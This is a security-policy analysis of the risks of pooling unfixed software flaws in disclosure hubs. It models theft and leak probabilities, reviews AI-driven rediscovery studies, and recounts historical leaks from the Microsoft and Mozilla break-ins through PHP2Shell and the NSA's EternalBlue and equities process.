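Dividing the stock among several hubs may reduce the damage from a theft, depending on what each hub holds. Suppose that every hub in the 10,000-flaw example has a 5% chance each year of a break-in in which the thief copies everything it holds. For comparison, suppose that without any hub, 500 vendors hold 20 flaws each, and that each vendor, being less well defended, has a 20% chance of a break-in. These percentages are illustrative.

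| Layout | Chance of at least one theft | Flaws lost in one theft | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 5% | 10,000 | 500 |
| Four hubs, a quarter of the stock each | 18.5% | 2,500 | 500 |
| Four hubs, a full copy each | 18.5% | 10,000 | 1,855 |
| 500 vendors, 20 flaws each | nearly 100% | 20 | 2,000 |

Splitting 10,000 vulnerabilities equally among four hubs, each with a 5% chance of being emptied by thieves in a given year, leaves the expected loss at 500 a year (4 × 5% × 2,500 = 5% × 10,000). It makes at least one theft more likely but the loss of all 10,000 very unlikely. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that thieves empty all four hubs in the same year is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000.

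If each hub keeps a full copy, a break-in at any one of them exposes the whole collection. With four hubs that each have a 5% chance of a break-in, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. For *k* hubs that each have a chance *p* of a break-in, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Hubs that exchange reports to remove duplicates move toward this layout, and Athena already passes findings to Akrites for disclosure.

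The same formula applies to an embargo among vendors. If 40 vendors know about a flaw and each has a 5% chance of losing the secret before the patch is out, the chance that it escapes is 87%. The secret can also escape without a break-in. The PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, said that Chainguard broke an embargo in October (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

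Reporting only to vendors gives the highest expected loss in the table, but a hub doesn't remove that loss. A vendor has to know about a flaw to fix it, so the hub adds a second copy. With a 20% risk at the vendor and 5% at the hub, the probability that a flaw leaks from at least one of them is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%, which raises the expected loss from 2,000 to 2,400.

A hub can make up for this by getting flaws fixed sooner. In the example, it has to cut the average wait from 10 weeks to about 8.3, since 24% of 8,300 is roughly 2,000. That seems achievable for a flaw shared by many vendors, where finding the right people takes weeks. A hub could do little to speed up the fix for a flaw in Chrome, and Google probably defends its systems at least as well as a hub would. If reports wait in a queue at the hub, as Moussouris fears will happen at Gold Eagle, the hub would delay fixes and add a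 place to steal from.

The comparison depends most on the assumption that *p* stays the same whatever the size of the hub. Moussouris's argument implies that *p* rises with size, since a bigger hub draws more attackers. If *p* rose in proportion to the number of flaws held, a hub with a quarter of the flaws would have a 1.25% risk, and four such hubs would lose 4 × 1.25% × 2,500 = 125 flaws on average instead of 500. Lorenc's argument implies that *p* falls with size, because a bigger hub can afford better security. If small hubs had a 10% risk each, four of them would lose 1,000 on average. There is no good data on which effect is larger. Moussouris is probably right about intelligence services, which know exactly what they want, while Lorenc's point matters more against ordinary criminals, who tend to take whatever is badly guarded.

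The hubs' independence from one another matters nearly as much. Several hubs may rent computers from the same cloud company or rely on the same login software, and one flaw in either could let an attacker into all of them. In the extreme case where all the hubs are always breached together, splitting the stock evenly among four hubs is no safer than keeping it in one.

The table also treats every stolen flaw as equally harmful. By VulnCheck's count, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, so a thief may want only the best hundred or so out of 10,000. A quarter of the store would then be nearly as useful to the thief as all of it, and splitting the store would mainly create more chances to lose something important. But if an attacker with many AI agents could use thousands of flaws at once, faster than anyone could respond, the number stolen would matter a great deal and splitting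 would help. The 1.4% figure comes from a period when attackers mostly had to choose among published flaws, so it is weak evidence about what they would do with a stolen store.

### Flaws that attackers would find anyway

A theft does less harm if the thief would soon have found the same flaws independently. If attackers would find a share *r* of the stock before anyone fixes it, the theft adds only the remaining share, 1 − *r*, to what they would have had. For years researchers thought *r* was small.

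The best-known estimate of how often outsiders find secret flaws comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They obtained data on 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group that had developed them and kept them secret, and checked whether anyone had since made the underlying flaws public. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found about 5.7% of a given stock in a year. At that rate, outsiders would find about 110 of 10,000 flaws during a 10-week wait.

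Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a higher figure the same year in *Taking Stock*. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library, and estimated that 15 to 20% were independently found by someone else within a year. Both teams measured rediscovery by humans, and much of the difference between their figures probably comes from which flaws they counted. RAND studied exploits for flaws that skilled people had chosen for their value and then hidden, while Herr and colleagues studied popular software that many researchers were examining for rewards.

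AI has raised the number of duplicate reports in some places. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, wrote that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were finding the same things with the same tools. According to new kernel documentation quoted by Slashdot, several researchers find the same bugs at once when they use AI, "often on the same day". The kernel's developers now want such bugs reported publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. In October three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attacks began before the embargo ended.

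Other evidence points to little overlap. Lorenc says that the findings submitted to Athena rarely duplicate one another, although they cluster in the same few dozen libraries. In the oss-security mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), one contributor had reported about a dozen AI-found flaws to a major project without being told that any was a duplicate. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents that coordinated through a shared forum found surprisingly few of the same flaws as agents that worked separately.

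These accounts are compatible if popular code contains many flaws but only a few are easy to find. People who give the same model a simple instruction to search the Linux kernel keep finding the easy ones, while longer and more varied searches find others. Lbath and colleagues see no sign that flaws are running out, because in software where the age of flaws is known, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in late 2026 as in 2025.

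Two experiments measured rediscovery directly. One, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), used 95 flaws that an AI tool made by the researchers' company, AISLE, had found in eight open-source projects. Ten inexpensive models each searched the old code four times. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws again, and all ten together found 85. The best model's four searches cost $128, or about $2 for each flaw found. But the researchers had told the models which files to look in, which a real attacker would first have to work out. A single search also typically found only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four.

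*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three models could find six flaws connected with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, covering three of the six flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once in 18, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, never did. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but flaws that Mythos found seem to have been much harder for other models to rediscover than most of AISLE's.

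Stolen flaws in C programs would probably stay valuable for longer than those in JavaScript programs, because AI models find a smaller share of them. In HoF-Bench, a typical model found 31% of the flaws in programs written in C, the language of OpenSSL and much other basic software, but 81% of those in JavaScript, a common language for websites.

None of this measures what attackers find, and the harm from a theft depends on that. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closest. It compares published flaws in the products of the large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with those of Chinese firms that had none. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%.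 The simplest explanation is that attackers had not yet found most of the additional flaws. If so, a thief who had stolen them before they became public would have gained a lot. The 70% is only approximate because Anthropic chose the firms and the data omit attacks that nobody noticed.

Mosk's data come from a short period when defenders had better tools than attackers. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out four months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. In Anthropic's test, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. A hub that gets a flaw fixed in 10 weeks can usually finish before the next freely available model arrives. Athena held its earliest findings for more than 100 days, most of a four-month lead.

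## How secrets have escaped from hubs

Details of unfixed software flaws have leaked from collections in several ways since 2003. Intruders broke into databases, insiders and trusted partners passed on information, details spread during embargoes, and outsiders worked out undisclosed flaws from published software changes. Some of the collections belonged to a single company rather than a hub, but they held the same kind of material.

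### Break-ins

In early 2013 hackers broke into the database where Microsoft tracked unfixed flaws in its own products, including Windows. The same group, known as Morpho or Wild Neutron, broke into Apple, Facebook and Twitter around the same time. Microsoft announced in February 2013 that intruders had reached a small number of its computers, but did not mention the database. The database breach became public in October 2017, when five former employees told Reuters about it. They said the database had been protected by little more than a password.

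Microsoft fixed the flaws, probably within months, and tried to find out whether anyone had used them in the meantime. It compared the dates in the database with the timing of attacks on other organizations. It found attacks that used some of the same flaws, but concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the former employees thought the study had too little data to support this conclusion, because it relied on automatic crash reports and good exploits often don't cause crashes. There is good evidence that the theft happened, but it is unknown whether it led to attacks.

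Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published much more about a similar break-in. In September 2015 it announced that an intruder had been reading restricted reports in its bug tracker. A user with special access had reused a password on another website, and the intruder got it from a breach there. The intruder had access from at least September 2014, and perhaps from a year earlier.

An intruder in Mozilla's bug tracker opened 185 restricted reports. Of these, 110 were confidential for reasons unrelated to security, 22 described minor security problems and 53 described serious flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 by the time the intruder read about them. Of the other ten, two stayed exploitable for less than a week, five for between 7 and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days. An advertisement on a Russian news site used one of the ten to search Firefox users' computers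 for files. Mozilla believed that the attacker had learned of the flaw from the tracker. It found no evidence that anyone had used the other nine.

These figures support Dan Lorenc's claim that a hub which fixes flaws quickly has less to lose, since four-fifths of the serious flaws were useless to the intruder. But the three slowest fixes gave the intruder 131 + 157 + 335 = 623 days of use, compared with at most 2 × 7 + 5 × 36 = 194 days for the other seven.

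In January 2024 intruders broke into CISA, the agency that now runs VINCE-NT, through flaws in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. A few days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same equipment. CISA took two systems offline. One of them, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, held chemical plants' security plans and their own assessments of their weak points. In June CISA told the plants that the data were encrypted and that it had found no evidence of copying, but that it could not rule out unauthorized access. As far as anyone has reported, neither system held records of software flaws and no attacks followed. The case still bears on Gold Eagle because CISA helps run it and was slow to protect itself against flaws it had warned other agencies about.

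VINCE, the software that CERT/CC built to handle vulnerability reports, has had vulnerabilities itself. cvelogic's *cert vince CVE Vulnerabilities* lists six, published between 2022 and 2024. The most serious, rated 8.8 out of 10, let a logged-in user plant data in a profile that could run as code on the server when someone opened the profile. An attacker who did this could probably have read cases. Another, from 2024, exposed information about users to other logged-in users, which matters because VINCE lets finders use pseudonyms.

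Several of the six flaws, including the most serious, could be exploited only with a login, and one of those required an administrator account. A login requirement protects VINCE less than it would a company's internal system, because finders and vendors all over the world have accounts. CERT/CC has fixed all six flaws, and there is no public report that anyone used them to read cases.

### Leaks by people trusted with the secret

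A hub's own employees can misuse its secrets without breaking in. HackerOne runs programs in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, so it holds unfixed flaws from many companies at once. In 2022, one of its employees spent about eleven weeks reading customers' reports, then contacted seven customers under a false name and asked them to pay for the same flaws. One customer complained about the threatening tone of the messages, and HackerOne traced and dismissed the employee. The employee disclosed the flaws only to companies that already knew about them, so no known attacks followed. If the employee had sold the reports to criminals instead, no customer would have received a suspicious message to report.

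In March 2003, someone using the name "hack4life" posted several of CERT/CC's unpublished reports to a public security mailing list. One described a weakness in an old version of Kerberos, a widely used login system, and another described a way to work out a server's secret key by timing its replies. CERT/CC had already sent the reports to the affected vendors, and its staff suspected that one of those recipients had leaked them. Another unpublished report appeared under the same name in June. No one has publicly identified the source, and there were no known attacks as a result.

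CERT/CC had little chance of tracing the leak because dozens of recipients had identical copies. VINCE has since replaced the e-mailed drafts with a shared discussion, which makes it easier to record who looked at what. But one careless user can now expose more because, according to CERT/CC, people who join a case late can read everything others posted earlier.

#### Microsoft's early-warning program

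The best-documented suspicions about trusted recipients concern the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008, Microsoft has used it to tell security companies about flaws shortly before releasing patches, so they can update their products to detect attacks. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to it and received the information at least 24 hours before the public, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Three episodes raised the question of whether members were leaking this information, and the evidence differs greatly between them.

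The clearest case is from 2012. Luigi Auriemma, an Italian researcher, had found a flaw in Windows Remote Desktop and sold it to the Zero Day Initiative, which passed it to Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 13 March 2012. Within about two days, code for crashing unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Auriemma recognized in it the data he had sent with his report, and it also contained what looked like a Microsoft case number. In May, Microsoft announced that Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, a Chinese network-security company, had broken its non-disclosure agreement, and removed it from the program that shares vulnerability details with security companies. The leaked code did not let anyone take over computers, and no large wave of attacks followed.

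In the 2021 case, attackers broke into tens of thousands of Exchange e-mail servers. Microsoft blamed the campaign on a Chinese espionage group it calls Hafnium, and suspected at least two Chinese companies in MAPP of leaking information about the flaws. Attacks began in early January, but Microsoft didn't send MAPP members its proof of concept until 23 February. A leak from the program therefore can't explain the first attacks, though it could explain why many more began at the end of February, a few days before the patches came out on 2 March. Some of the attackers' tools reportedly resembled the proof of concept, but Microsoft has not published evidence against the companies.

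The 2025 case is even less clear. At a hacking contest in Berlin in May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. The Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, gave the details to Microsoft. Dustin Childs of the initiative said that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft later dated the first attacks to 7 July, one day before it released patches. The patches were incomplete, and the attackers got past them and breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons.

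The timing fits a leak from MAPP, but it fits other explanations too:

- A member of MAPP, or someone who had hacked one, could have passed the details on.
- Microsoft's own staff could have been the source. ProPublica found that an engineering team in China had maintained SharePoint for years and had recently been fixing bugs in the version that the hackers attacked.
- The attackers could have found the flaws themselves, perhaps after hearing that the contest had produced a working attack on SharePoint.
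- The later attacks could have come from studying the incomplete patches, though this can't explain attacks on 7 July.

Microsoft said it had "multiple working theories on the cause", but it did not publish its findings. No one has publicly shown that a member leaked.

Microsoft changed the program anyway, in July 2025. Members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, no longer get proof-of-concept code. They get a general written description with the patch, so they have no head start. The spokesperson tied the new rule to reporting laws, and it applies to companies that nobody has accused of anything. BusinessWorld's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* also links the change to experts' suspicions of a leak.

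Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne called the change "fantastic", because Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives. His argument seems right regardless of who leaked the SharePoint flaws, since a member's good intentions are not much of a safeguard if the law requires it to hand flaws to a ministry. However, the change delays protection for the Chinese members' customers. It also would not have helped prevent the SharePoint attacks if the attackers got the flaws from Microsoft's own team or found them through their own research.

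### PHP2Shell, October 2026

In 2026, an embargo of about 70 days collapsed within a day. It covered two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to run code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the maintainers had already known about part of the problem since 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP could later treat half-finished data as valid. Nobody had found a practical way to attack it, and every proposed fix either broke existing programs or caused other problems. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work repeatedly stalled. No outsider is known to have learned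 of it in those two years.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP for OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent another report on 24 August. Fixing the flaw then became the Foundation's top priority.

PHP's developers could not protect users by themselves because they publish only source code. Most people install versions built by others, such as the makers of the Linux systems Debian and Red Hat, who needed the patch early. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the team also briefed companies that filter web traffic, such as Cloudflare, so they could block attacks on sites that patched late. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100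 vendors were working under the embargo.

Even if each of the 100 vendors had only a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. To keep the overall risk at 10%, each vendor's chance would have to be about 0.1%.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw to PHP's maintainers |
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
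| 17 October | Chainguard gets the full details, and Amazon records the first known attempt to exploit the flaw |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, later | The maintainers bring the release forward a day, and Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired versions |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Planned time of the coordinated release |

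#### How the word got out

*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a user called petecooper posted the two CVE numbers on Hacker News, a discussion forum. The post included the planned release date of 22 October and the claim that both flaws let attackers take over servers. The user later apologized, saying they had wanted to alert other people who schedule PHP updates and had not known about any embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* adds that other people were leaking too. A contact had told petecooper about the flaws, so someone closer to the secret had already shared it.

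The post did not explain how the flaws worked, but Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, said people everywhere immediately started looking for them and trying to build exploits. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) quotes him as saying that the group had predicted this.

Chainguard's experience suggests that a hint and a simple AI search were enough to find the flaw. Lorenc says that after the hint on 16 October, the company gave an AI model a basic prompt to look for serious flaws in PHP and found the same one that night. The open-source developer quoted by Schneier had a similar experience. Lorenc had reason to stress how easy the search was, since he was defending a decision that others had criticized.

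Calif then published its video, which showed the attack working and revealed more details. The company deleted it, but copies circulated. The Foundation believes the video sped up other people's attempts to write exploits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). It checked several of the exploits that appeared that evening and found none that worked. Dusch said some of them succeeded only against a server that their creators had specially modified.

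#### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard, like other suppliers, had received the patch in advance. It published repaired versions more than six hours before the agreed time, while many suppliers were still preparing theirs. An attacker could then compare Chainguard's repaired version with an old one to find the flaw, before most PHP users had a fix to install.

Lorenc gave three reasons, detailed in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026): the flaw had been easy to find and exploit, a lot was already public, and several vendors in the group had reported seeing exploits in use. He added that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of exploitation, and that anyone could download Chainguard's repaired versions, not just customers. Adermann replied that the vendors had seen only people "probing, trying to exploit", and that Chainguard acted "without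 any communication with the PHP team". Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Neither has made clear exactly who was told and when.

Both sides accepted that exploitation would justify releasing early, since PHP's maintainers had reserved the right to do the same. They disagreed over whether failed attempts count. Barnes argues that they can't, because someone is always probing and no embargo would last. This is persuasive for a flaw that attackers have not heard of, but weaker for one whose CVE numbers and type are already public, because more attempts are then a sign that attackers are getting closer to exploiting it.

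Barnes has a stronger objection, that one member made the choice for about 100. Users of Chainguard's versions were protected six hours before everyone else, and attackers could study the fix during that time. If any member may end an embargo when it judges the risk too high, the most impatient member sets the date for all. There is no evidence that anyone built a working exploit from Chainguard's files in those six hours, so the harm may have been small.

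#### The attacks that followed

The first known attempt to exploit the flaw came on 17 October, three days before the forum post, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whoever made the attempt, which Amazon detected, may have heard about the flaw from a participant or found it independently. Large numbers of attempts began shortly after the patches came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). This usually happens whether or not a flaw has leaked.

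Most of those attempts seem to have failed. In late October the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on researchers' decoy servers but of no real breaches. Sanabria thought defenders were lucky that the flaws were very hard to exploit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of website hacks. The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, published five days later, refers to an exploit that "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

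During the emergency, the UK took more than 30 government services offline, and Dutch, German, Belgian and French authorities shut down websites as a precaution. Some of this disruption would have happened without a leak, because administrators had to install the patches anyway. But they had less time to prepare, and some took sites offline before they had a patch.

### Working out the secret from outside

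A secret can get out even if nobody leaks it, because outsiders can see how a fix changes the software. An analyst can compare the program before and after a patch. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one did not, the flaw probably involves messages that are too long. The analyst then has to work out how a message reaches that part of the program and what an overlong one would do. Source code makes the comparison easy, but the comparison also works on finished programs, because specialists and AI models can translate them back into a readable form. Dusch said of Chainguard's early release that anyone could now turn even a finished program into an exploit much faster than before.

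On 17 July 2026, the developers of WordPress, the most widely used program for running websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let a stranger take over a standard site. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). By contrast, the details of Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw stayed secret for 13 days after its patch in 2008. The comparison is rough, because the two flaws were very different and the DNS patch hid the details unusually well.

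An unusual software change can also draw attention to a flaw before it is officially announced. In late 2017 Linux developers rushed through a large change to the way the system separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down, and the developers gave little reason for it. Intel, Google and others were keeping quiet about processor flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that let one program read another's secrets. They planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed the rush and guessed that the reason was a serious hardware flaw. The news site The Register published an outline of the problem on 2 January, and the companies brought their announcement forward to the next day, ending a seven-month embargo.

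On 20 October 2026, an emergency update to the programming language Go gave away a concern about eight keys used to sign website certificates. A certificate is a digital document that vouches for a website's identity, and browsers and other programs check it when they connect to the site. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates with secret keys, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public keys. The update made Go programs reject certificates signed with the eight keys. The Go team mentioned "specific security concerns" but did not name the company that owned the keys.

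The update listed the keys only as hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from longer data. A key cannot be recovered from its hash, but certificate authorities' certificates are in public records, so anyone can hash the known keys and look for a match. A commenter looked up the eight hashes in certificate records and matched all of them to the Indian certificate authority eMudhra. *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the match without independent verification. Three days earlier, Mozilla had blocked six certificates in Firefox from one of eMudhra's branches, and it kept the related bug report closed.

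The update revealed which company the problem probably concerned, but not what the problem was. That left outsiders with much less to search. Neither Go nor Mozilla has explained publicly what happened, and no known attacks resulted from the disclosure. Once the Go team decided to block the keys, it probably could not have hidden the name, because every Go program had to contain the list of blocked keys.

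Small administrative details can also reveal secrets. Before PHP's patches came out, the researcher Kevin Beaumont used the project's pre-release builds to predict correctly which four versions would contain the fixes. A hub can leave similar traces when it reserves a CVE number, invites an unusual set of vendors to a case or asks several of them to release updates on the same day. Someone who learns that many cloud companies are preparing for a PHP release knows which program to search for the flaw.

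### Which route is commonest

Most of the known leaks came from people or companies trusted with the information. They include whoever leaked the CERT/CC reports in 2003, DPtech in 2012, the HackerOne employee in 2022 and at least three parties to the PHP embargo (petecooper's source, Calif and Chainguard). Thieves are known to have read about unfixed flaws in two break-ins, at Microsoft and Mozilla. Inferring flaws from patches is more common than either kind of leak, since attackers can try it on any patch, but by then users have a fix to install.

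The break-ins exposed more flaws at a time than the leaks by trusted partners, which mostly involved one flaw or a handful, often close to the day of the patch. The break-ins also led to the only attack that a victim has publicly traced to a stolen collection, the one on Firefox users. A hub that prepared only for leaks by partners, the most common kind, could therefore overlook break-ins, which would do it the most damage.

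The known cases are also a poor guide to how often secrets escape in each way, because some ways are more likely to be discovered than others.

| Case | How the public found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's reports, 2003 | The leaker posted them | None |
| MAPP, 2012 | The finder recognized his own data in public code | About two days after the patch |
| Microsoft's database, 2013 | Former employees told a reporter | More than four years |
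| Mozilla's tracker, 2015 | Mozilla announced it | At least a year after the first access |
| HackerOne, 2022 | A customer complained about a message | About three months after the first access |
| PHP, 2026 | A forum user posted the CVE numbers | None after the post, but someone had talked before it |

In most of these cases someone published the secret, behaved clumsily or decided to confess. An intelligence service that copied a hub's collection and used two or three flaws against carefully chosen targets would do none of these things. Its victims would see an attack that used an unknown flaw, but no evidence that the attacker had stolen the flaw rather than found it. Microsoft's investigators faced this problem even though they knew about the theft and had the dates.

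Suppose the public eventually hears about 60% of leaks by trusted people but only 10% of break-ins. Six known leaks and two known break-ins would then mean about 10 leaks and 20 break-ins in total, so break-ins would be more common than leaks. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones, but break-ins by skilled attackers are very likely harder to notice than leaks.

Estimating how often embargoes leak also requires knowing how many held, and nobody publishes that count. CERT/CC has handled thousands of cases, and companies share unfixed flaws with each other every day. Six leaks would be a 1% failure rate among 600 embargoes, but 0.01% among 60,000. For a hub with 5,000 flaws under embargo, the first rate would mean 50 leaks on average. The second would mean an average of one leak every two years if all 5,000 flaws were replaced with new ones annually.

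## When a government keeps flaws for its own use

An intelligence service can get flaws from a hub that its own government runs without breaking into it. The NSA, which President Trump told Treasury to consult about Gold Eagle, both defends networks and breaks into them, and the same flaw matters to both jobs. If its staff find a hole in Windows and tell Microsoft, the patch protects every hospital but also closes a way into the NSA's targets, such as a foreign ministry, because they all run the same program. If the staff keep quiet, they can go on using the hole, but so can anyone else who finds it.

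In 2013 a panel of advisers to President Barack Obama proposed moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. Obama did not adopt the idea, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and eavesdropping branches. It created a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, but the directorate still reports to the NSA director, who also commands the military's hackers at US Cyber Command.

### From a secret policy to Heartbleed

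The vulnerabilities equities process is the procedure US agencies use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. An agency's "equity" is its stake in the decision. The process grew out of a 2008 cybersecurity directive by President George W. Bush and took effect on 16 February 2010. The policy was secret, and the public saw a redacted text only in 2015, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it.

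The process became a public issue because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. Researchers disclosed it on 7 April 2014. Four days later Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this the same day, and nobody has since produced evidence that it knew.

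On 28 April Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, explained in a blog post what the government would have done if it had known. He wrote that the process leaned toward disclosure and that the White House had "reinvigorated" it, which suggests that agencies had been neglecting it. But he would not rule out keeping some flaws secret. He listed nine questions he wanted answered about each flaw, including how widely people use the software, how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it would notice someone else using the flaw, and whether agencies could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it.

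### EternalBlue

When Daniel wrote this, the NSA was already using a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It had built a tool called EternalBlue, which could take over a machine without a password or a click from the user. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used the tool for more than five years. One compared using it to fishing with dynamite, and another called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Some officials worried about what would happen if the tool leaked, and discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. It is not publicly known whether the equities board ever reviewed the flaw.

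On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some of the NSA's hacking tools online. The files dated from 2013 and included an exploit for a flaw in Cisco firewalls that Cisco didn't know about, so the NSA had apparently kept the flaw secret for three years. In January 2017 the group advertised a set of Windows tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit. Investigators have never publicly established how the group got the files.

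Two attacks followed:

- WannaCry, which the US and Britain later blamed on North Korea, began on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.
- NotPetya began on 27 June. Russian military intelligence planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

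The NSA's critics argue that it left hundreds of millions of computers vulnerable for years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the tool's theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

Defenders of the NSA reply that the patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck and 105 days old when NotPetya did. Organizations that hadn't installed it by then might have ignored an earlier one too. Attackers can also study any patch to find the flaw it fixes, so disclosure in 2012 might have led to a worm that year. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it reached machines that had the patch.

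The NSA's defenders are right that slow patching caused much of the damage. But the Shadow Brokers leaked a finished tool that specialists had spent years making reliable, which gave attackers much more than a patch reveals. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, attackers would have had to write their own tool, and many of the machines that WannaCry hit would have received the fix years earlier through routine updates. A better argument for the NSA is the value of the intelligence it gathered, but that intelligence is secret, so outsiders can't weigh it against the damage.

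A government can also reveal a flaw by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group it calls Buckeye had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, over a year before the Shadow Brokers published the Windows tools. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt them from traces of an NSA attack. Others may also find the same flaw independently. At the rates researchers measured before AI, the chance of this happening within five years is between 25% and 67%.

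### The charter of 2017

The White House published the equities process on 15 November 2017, seven months after EternalBlue leaked. Dark Reading (2017) presented this as a response to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak. Rob Joyce, the official in charge, had previously run the NSA's main hacking unit. He defended keeping some flaws, saying they let the government act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

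The White House's 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Agencies are to disclose these flaws unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency that learned of the flaw describes it, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
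| Notice | The secretariat, which the NSA runs, tells the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Claims | Agencies with a stake agree or object | 5 business days |
| Talks | Agencies that disagree try to settle the matter | 7 business days |
| Board | The Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote | Meets monthly |
| Appeal | An agency with a stake can take the result to the National Security Council | No fixed limit |
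| Disclosure | Usually the submitting agency tells the maker | 7 business days, when possible |
| Review | The board reconsiders each flaw it has kept | Every year |

If nobody objects, the software's maker can learn of a flaw within 13 business days. A dispute takes 13 business days to reach the board and may wait a month for the next meeting. Disclosure can then take up to 7 more days, bringing the total to about eight weeks even without an appeal.

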